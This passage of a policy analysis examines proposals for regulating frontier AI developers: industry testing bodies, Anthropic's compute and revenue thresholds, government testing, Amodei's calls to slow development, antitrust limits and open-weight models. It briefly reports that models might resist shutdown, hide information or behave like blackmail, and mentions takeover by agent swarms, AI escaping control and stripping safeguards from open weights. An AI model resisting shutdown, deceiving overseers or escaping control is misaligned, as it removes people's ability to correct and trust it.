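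Industry funding is attractive because a body that wants to hire AI researchers needs far more money than Congress usually gives a small agency. FINRA's enforcement record is less encouraging. Tech Trenches cites law professor Andrew Tuch's study of all FINRA disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013. He found penalties against only 18 investment bankers, and none for their advice on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the system a failure. The low count could also mean that bankers behaved well, though those years include the financial crisis.

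Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports similar criticism from people who know the system. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than spend the money to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

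An AI version would probably depend more on its members than FINRA does. FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, and a broker that deals with the public generally has to join. If five AI developers each paid a fifth of the budget for a voluntary scheme, the body would lose 20 percent of its income if any one of them left. The developers would also help write the first tests. Hassabis recognises this problem and wants the body to eventually write its own secret tests, but he gives no date. Tech Trenches would require independent tests from the first day and pay for them with public money.

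Hassabis does not mention appeals, and his plan would be better if it followed FINRA's example on them. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. A start-up would especially need a right of appeal if it failed a test that its competitors had helped write.

The 30-day review would cost an entrant more than the fee. A start-up with no sales that spends $1 billion a year would spend about $82 million in 30 days. Some of that could go towards developing its next model, but an incumbent would have revenue from its existing models during the review.

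Hassabis's rivals liked the idea. Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. These companies agree on little, and they may have supported the plan because it was sensible or because it offered a regulator they could accept. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory.

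### Anthropic's threshold and the small developer

Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and only if they have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual budget for AI research and development above $1 billion.

Critics attacked the first condition at the end of November, after Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic supported applied "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, pointed out that Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, while today's leading models use about 10^27. The threshold is about 1 percent of what those models use and a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws.

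The arithmetic is correct. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with $1.4 billion for 10^27. The critics would be right if the draft used computing power alone, because it would then cover many small companies and some universities.

The published accounts do not make clear whether the draft keeps the June framework's financial condition. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the condition to the framework and does not say whether the draft repeats it. CNA's report does not give the draft's definition of a covered developer either. Anthropic says the draft translates the framework into legislative language, which suggests but does not prove that the condition survived. The critics' evidence is also inconclusive, because the passage on Hot Air concerns the definition of a frontier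 *model*. California's SB 53 also defines a frontier model by computing power alone, but uses revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties.

If Anthropic's plan still includes the financial condition, it would impose no duties on the start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $167 million training run, whereas California would require that company to publish a short report. Anthropic's threshold is better than New York's at covering well-funded companies with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, would come under Anthropic's framework if it trained a large enough model and spent more than $1 billion a year.

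Mid-sized companies have the most reason to complain. For example, a company might earn $600 million a year from a coding assistant built on other developers' models, perhaps as one of Anthropic's best customers, and then train its own model for $15 million to save money. It would be well below the computing threshold in California and New York, but Anthropic's framework would apply in full. The company would need an independent evaluator, a risk report every six months and strong protection against spies. If this cost $20 million a year, the company would be spending 3.3 percent of its revenue on compliance, more than it spent training the model.

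Anthropic could answer that a model this cheap may still be dangerous, which is a fair reason for a low threshold. The low threshold would be easier to accept if the duties increased with a model's measured capabilities, and Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later. The framework should also specify whether a developer that adapts an open-weight model has to count the computing power others used to train it.

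### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks said in August that Anthropic wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, also reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tried hard to design rules that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage, with exemptions based on revenue, training costs or capability.

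Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, took Amodei's side. He noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow more safety rules than AI developers do. He accepted that big chains find it easier to comply, but thought customers were better off with the rules. He also pointed out that regulation is not the main reason a few companies dominate the car industry.

These examples show that an industry can have both safety rules and competition, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of requiring approval before release. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government later tests some of them and can order recalls. European authorities approve each type of car before sale, and Europe still has many carmakers, so prior approval need not destroy competition. But carmakers can plan years ahead for an established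 set of tests, which AI developers do not have.

Sacks's strongest argument is his warning about queues, which applies to any compulsory test with too few testers. Yet in July he said that Hassabis's standards body had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Models would have to wait for that body too once its tests became compulsory. His real objection seems to be to government testers, and an industry-funded body would suit the companies he invests in better only if they had a say in it. On China, Hassabis would apply the tests to any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it came from, which would protect American developers from unequal treatment at home but not in other markets.

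### Could the government test five developers itself?

Most of these plans, like the audit laws, assume that the country needs a new industry of private evaluators. Fatima Faisal Khan questions this in the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials to do themselves. With roughly five frontier developers, she argues, the government could assess them directly. That might be quicker to set up, and evaluators would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. Officials can also see secret intelligence about weapons that private evaluators would need clearance to see.

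A House draft that Khan cites implied funding for CAISI of about $100 million a year. At $400,000 per specialist, the figure assumed earlier for private auditors, that would pay for 250 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else, or 50 for each developer. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic. The main difficulty would be hiring the specialists, because the government pays less than the developers do and nearly everyone with the right experience has worked for a developer.

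A government tester such as CAISI does not depend on developers for money, but it is exposed to politics because it answers to the president. The Trump administration replaced its first choice of CAISI director, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn.

OpenAI's blueprint depends heavily on CAISI's capacity, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI had three teams that could each test one model a month, it would complete 36 tests a year. If five developers each released a new version every month, 24 of the 60 versions would go out untested. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and proposes a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

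If the default were the opposite, and a model could not go on sale until the agency finished testing it, officials could keep a company out of the market by doing nothing. An extension with a fixed end is a reasonable compromise, especially if the agency has to test the most capable models first.

### Existing rules and the government's informal power

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework for pre-release testing, under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, notes that the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

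On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. A Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies keep these commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

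The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary system for the models it covers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

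This comes closer to licensing than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has proposed, although a developer could still release its model if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has both, but it is secretive, and a company that disagreed with its recommendations might struggle to find out the reasons for them.

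The government has already interfered with releases without such a law. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. OpenAI then agreed to offer GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. The Cato Institute argues that the administration gave little or no justification for its action against Anthropic. It also quotes a warning from Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, about companies that do not "cooperate". The executive does not have to meet published criteria or explain its decisions, and Cato sees no route of appeal. A president could use this power to punish a company for its chatbot's political opinions.

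Cato opposes most AI regulation, but its complaint has substance, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would let only one department halt a model, and only with a judge's approval. That would make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous model quickly, and it would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June. It would also protect smaller developers if the law covered them. They need that protection more, because few of them could survive three weeks without their main product or get a White House meeting to ask for its return.

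## Anthropic's call to slow AI development, and its public offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Days later, according to Quartz (2026), it called for a way for developers and governments to slow or pause frontier AI together. On 12 September, while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a limit on how fast companies build their next models, which testing before release does not provide. Anthropic published the prospectus in late October and listed on Nasdaq in November. Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November, less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

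Anthropic was therefore asking investors to fund more powerful AI while asking governments to slow its development. Its critics call this marketing or an attempt at regulatory capture. Judging that charge requires working out what a developer gains and loses by warning that its product is dangerous.

### The two essays

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development by helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

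Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators. Next, developers in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him the same day, though Altman promised to take only the first step.

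The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release;
- the government or licensed testers would examine models, with power to block releases and internal training;
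- embedded evaluators would work inside each developer;
- developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- developers could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He also wanted states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections. That goes further than Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws.

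Anthropic adopted a shorter wait for itself. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company can drop them.

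### How much time a wait would buy

The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the previous model lets researchers work at 1.8 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2 times, they would do 12.6 days' worth of new-model work during the wait and lose 1.4 days. With a 90-day wait, they would lose nine days.

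The delay is longer if a new model is far better than the last. If it raised the researchers' speed from 2 times to 20 times, the 14-day wait would set research back by 12.6 days and the 90-day wait by 81. A waiting period therefore slows research only a little while models improve gradually, but much more if one improves suddenly, which is the situation Amodei fears.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks developers should stop altogether, makes a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that AI escapes human control after six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, if nobody made any progress during them. By the same method, six 90-day waits would add almost a year and a half. His main objection is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its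 competitors do.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied to the essay that "laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until Congress regulates it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project feared "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Olney's advice to the railways raises a similar concern, since a weak rule can satisfy the public and prevent a strong one. But Amodei's outline goes beyond nominal supervision because it would let testers block training.

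### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Competitors who agree to produce less usually violate the act, because scarcity raises prices. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal, whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against the harm. A promise to train smaller models, or to release them later, could count as a restriction on output.

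Safety is a poor defence for an agreement not to compete. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous in that profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, points to a European precedent that is closer to AI. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers that slowed down together would also be open to suspicion of collusion, even if their reasons were better than the carmakers'.

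Within about a week of the first essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company illegally agreed to slow development, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and executives' praise for an essay on social media is not obviously one. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay, which made Amodei's call to slow down look hollow but will help the company defend itself against the lawsuit.

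Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that restricts them all. The leading case comes from the conflict between railways and truckers that Stigler studied. Railways had run a publicity campaign against trucks and persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint efforts to influence legislation, even if the purpose is to hurt a competitor. The only major exception is for sham campaigns, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files just to burden its rival. The law thus protects the kind of lobbying that worries scholars of capture, because banning it would punish people for petitioning their government.

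The government could solve the companies' legal problem in several ways. If Congress imposed a 90-day wait, each developer would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with anyone. Without a new law, officials could use the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty. It allows the government to bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence, and companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do. A "business review letter", in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a plan, offers much less protection, because private plaintiffs can still sue for three times their losses.

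Government supervision would not guarantee that a slowdown benefits the public. The Civil Aeronautics Board supervised the airlines for 40 years and kept fares high. A supervised slowdown would need an official who could see the evidence of danger and end the arrangement once the danger had passed.

Antitrust officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that developers could already cooperate lawfully on safety. In 2014 the two agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that similar guidance could cover flaws in models. Such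 guidance would not necessarily cover release dates or the pace of development.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the developers' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

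### Slowing down alone

David Sacks, by then chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, answered the first essay a day later. In a post reprinted by the conservative site Townhall (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their two companies were the frontier and, by their own account, were extending their lead, so they could slow down without an antitrust exemption or anyone's permission. He said that if they did not, he would conclude that the essay was another attempt at regulatory capture.

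Sacks is right about the law. A company may slow down on its own, and a second may do the same as long as the two have not negotiated it. The usual objection is that a company that slows down alone loses its place to one that does not. Anthropic gave this reason in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

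A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulty. Two developers sharing a $100 billion market each earn $50 billion if they move at the same speed, but if only one slows down, it earns $30 billion and its rival earns $70 billion. Each company that races also adds $8 billion to each company's expected accident costs.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | $50 billion | $22 billion |
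| The company races | $62 billion | $34 billion |

Each company earns $12 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does. But if both race, each earns $34 billion, compared with $50 billion if both slow down. They therefore have an honest reason to want a rule that binds them both. This argument for coordination depends on the danger being real, because if accidents cost the companies nothing, they would gain from slowing down together only if it let them charge more or spend less, which is what antitrust officials suspect.

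Anthropic's finances suggest that slowing down would hurt it commercially. In its prospectus, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

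But the penalty does not rule out every delay. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the six-week training delay postponed release by six weeks and reduced sales by 10 percent during that time, Anthropic would lose about $770 million. At the end of June it had roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could clearly afford this delay, and by November it had started one of this length without waiting for its competitors. The argument for coordination is much stronger for a year-long delay, because a developer could lose its position in the market.

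### What a developer can gain from a warning

The oldest charge is that warnings advertise the product. Delouya (2025) reported in *AI CEO says technology 'moving very quickly,' could soon replace more jobs* that critics suspected Amodei's predictions served his image or his technology's market position. The charge is plausible for some warnings, because a company that says its product could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs is also telling employers how much they could save on wages. Amodei answered in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that people could already verify some of his claims, while others would depend on the future.

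Developers have also attracted attention by withholding models. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, declined to release the full version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that used it to find security flaws in important software. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* cites a ProMarket analysis which suggested that the arrangement might break antitrust law and noted that AI companies had previously overstated security risks to justify restricting access.

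Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and that exclusivity made the model famous. But software makers can check reported flaws themselves, so Anthropic would soon have been embarrassed if the model had not found any. The company also gave up general sales of its best model. The publicity may have been worth more than those sales, but nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to know.

Other warnings make bad advertising. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail", and few businesses want to buy software like that. Sacks similarly wrote that the market already punishes unpredictable models, and concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down. If he is right, part of Amodei's proposal is good business, which would make it less noble but would also weaken the claim that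 its purpose is to hurt competitors.

The evidence on recruitment comes directly from Amodei, who wrote that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, so that those companies will copy the practice. This is a large advantage in a business where a few hundred researchers can decide which company leads. But people can also leave when they think Anthropic has not lived up to its reputation for responsibility. Two of its researchers, Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton, left shortly before the first essay, and both warned that companies were racing to build machines smarter than people.

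The waiting period is badly suited to keeping out entrants, although warnings might lead to rules that do. It restricts a company whose new model is significantly more capable than existing ones, so it affects the leader first. A company that was catching up could probably use its new model immediately. The tests and capability thresholds could burden newcomers more, depending on how Congress defined "near the frontier". According to Lawfare, start-ups already dispute that revenue exemptions like those in SB 53 spare them compliance work.

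A general slowdown could also help Anthropic by letting it, like the other leaders, sell its current model for longer before a better or cheaper one replaced it. Yeni Şafak reports that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, and that the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97 percent since the end of 2024. If only the leaders slowed down, the downloadable models would catch up sooner. A protectionist motive would therefore be more plausible if Anthropic wanted the limits to cover companies that are behind it.

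Anthropic also has an interest in how carefully its competitors behave. It told investors that a serious incident at any developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. American nuclear operators faced the same problem after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A company in this position gains from predictable rules that make its competitors safer, and so does the public if the rules work as intended.

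Sacks suspects that the developers want regulatory approval to escape product liability, but Anthropic says its draft bill would leave victims free to sue. The victims' lawyers could even use the public warnings in Amodei's essays to show that Anthropic had foreseen the danger.

### What a warning can cost

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its positions on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico's. Anthropic had already experienced some of this in a different form when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk, but it did so because Anthropic had refused to allow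 certain military uses, not because it had warned about risk.

The commercial cost of the warnings is harder to distinguish from the effects of ordinary business. Anthropic's growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. The warnings probably didn't cause the slowdown, because most of the third quarter came before the first essay and customers had complaints about several of Anthropic's models.

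Slowing down would not save Anthropic much money in the near future either. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay most of this however fast it develops new models. It could use idle training chips to serve customers, but only if they wanted more of its existing models. A company with large fixed costs and a product that becomes outdated within months would normally want to move faster.

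### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including risks to humanity. The length of that section is weaker evidence of sincerity or salesmanship than the headlines suggested, because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of to avoid being sued over an omission. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites an expert on share offerings who said long lists are common, although SpaceX's was only 38 pages.

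Anthropic's disclosures about its business are more revealing, since it could face lawsuits for misleading investors on this subject too. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that the company said returns on its safety spending were unclear and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was inherent to staying at the frontier. They also report that the company said about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. That week was before the call to slow down, and the figure leaves out work that needs people more than computers.

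Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the prospectus that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors without it. Amodei opposes only the full version, in which models build their successors without human understanding. The two positions are compatible in principle, but a company that depends on getting close to the full version has a strong incentive to decide that the danger begins at a slightly later stage than the one it has reached.

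Investors cannot force Anthropic to speed up or slow down, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. This makes it harder for Amodei to blame shareholders if Anthropic does not slow down, since people who buy the shares know that the founders could accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

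Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They fell below that price in the week before the second essay, and rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. Parekh connects the rise with the essay, but Reuters reported it without giving a cause, and one morning's trading in a new stock is weak evidence. Still, a rise would be odd if investors had expected the new measures to cost the company much. For a company worth $1 trillion, 8 percent is $80 billion, about a hundred times the estimated cost of the six-week delay. Even if the essay explained only a small part of the rise, that part would have exceeded the cost of the delay. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little, or expected them to prevent an expensive accident, or been reacting to something else.

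### Lobbying and campaign money

Charlie Bullock, the policy researcher who had called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable", welcomed the second essay but said the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". By his count it had supported one federal bill, its own, which contained almost nothing that Amodei was now recommending. Bullock thought everything about Anthropic's lobbying was consistent with a company that wanted to race ahead with as little democratic oversight as possible.

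"Everything" is too strong, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 when the other large developers did not, and it publicly supported compulsory audits in Illinois. But Bullock has identified the right gap. If the essay describes what Anthropic wants, the October draft was a poor attempt to get it, and the two are only about seven weeks apart. He also proposed a fair way to settle the matter, which is to have somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

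Lobbying filings cannot settle the question, because they list sums and bills but usually not which side the lobbyist took or what changes the company requested. According to the filings, Anthropic spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $720,000 in 2024. OpenAI spent roughly as much in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million.

Campaign money is easier to interpret because the political funds have declared their aims. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By the start of 2026 it said it had raised $125 million. Brockman gave as an individual, and he and his wife also gave $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates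 who favour safeguards on AI.

On those early figures, the opponents of regulation had about six times as much money. Anthropic's $20 million shows that it was willing to pay for its stated position and annoy the party in power, but not that it wants strict rules, since "safeguards" could mean anything from SB 53 to a licence. The donations also make OpenAI's motives harder to judge. In September 2026 the company asked for mandatory national rules, after its president had helped to pay for a campaign against state ones. A company that prefers federal law could hold both positions, but the combination would also suit one that wanted to avoid regulation.

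### The interests on the other side

People who dismiss the danger often have as much at stake as those who warn of it. Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks profit when start-ups do. Jensen Huang, who disagreed with Amodei's call in September, runs Nvidia, and a slower industry would need fewer of its chips. The subscribers who sued want damages, and politicians who would ban superintelligence may win votes from people who fear it.

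These interests are comparable in size, but they don't affect every statement equally. An investor who says AI is safe is recommending what he sells. A developer who says AI is dangerous may be advertising AI's power or admitting a fault that will reduce sales and invite lawsuits, so the content of the warning matters in telling which.

Both sides also have an incentive to take too much risk, because a developer cannot pay damages greater than its assets and its investors can lose only what they put in. This applies to Anthropic's shareholders as well as to Andreessen Horowitz, so even a sincere developer has a financial reason to choose a shorter delay than the public would want.

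## Restrictions on use, on open-weight models and on Chinese models

Governments can also restrict what people do with AI, limit developers' freedom to publish a model's parameters, and control which countries' models a business may run. Each kind of restriction burdens different companies, and developers have tended to favour the kind that suits their own business.

### Who bears the cost

A rule about uses of AI, such as hiring or medicine, falls mostly on the businesses that deploy a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who prefer to regulate large developers as companies, use a Texas bill to show how far such a rule can reach. HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or health care. It covered developers, distributors and business users, except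 small businesses. An employer might have needed both a plan and an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Developers would also have lost sales if the paperwork deterred customers from using AI.

Rules about models apply to developers. This makes sense for dangers that arise in training, because a buyer such as a hospital cannot tell whether a model tends to deceive people. But the law then has to identify the dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's small o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding in 2024, although its training compute almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

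Some duties continue after release, such as monitoring users, cutting off abusers or withdrawing a faulty model. A closed developer can do all of this because customers reach the model through its servers. An open-weight developer can do none of it once people have downloaded the model, so it could comply only by not publishing the weights. A law that imposes such duties can therefore ban open-weight models without mentioning them. SB 1047's shutdown requirement avoided this problem by covering only models under the developer's control.

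### The companies' preferences

In March 2025, IBM urged the White House to speed up adoption of American open-source AI and argued that openness had always improved safety and security (IBM, 2025). IBM publishes open-weight models and earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so cheap models help it sell its services. Meta's objection to SB 1047 on behalf of open-source developers likewise suited its strategy of giving models away.

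Both companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July from 25 companies and other organisations. The letter asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when thousands of businesses run their own. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups that build on open models, also signed.

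OpenAI and Google signed the letter that weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI wanted them to fit within a national framework but had not explained how that would work. Signing the letter committed OpenAI to very little, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do about a bill.

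Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He opposed barring American businesses from using Chinese open models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He admitted that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition".

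This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it sells closed models and would gain from the ban that Amodei rejected. But mandatory tests could also keep some open models off the market, depending on how testers treat safeguards that users can remove.

### The safety argument

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, and anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards. NIST (2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, though the model may resist hostile prompts better than other Chinese open models. In a joint report, two House committee chairmen put the cost of removing safeguards from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

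*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, one test had 70 separate tasks, and another simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the models could break into a well-guarded company.

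The House report also gives some evidence of real misuse. It describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It also cites an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer has a commercial reason to publicise this finding, but NIST also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model.

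Nvidia's letter accepts that nobody can control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. Amodei doubts that defenders will always gain more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while a vaccine campaign takes years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and fix a flaw, although a small hospital may take months to install the fix.

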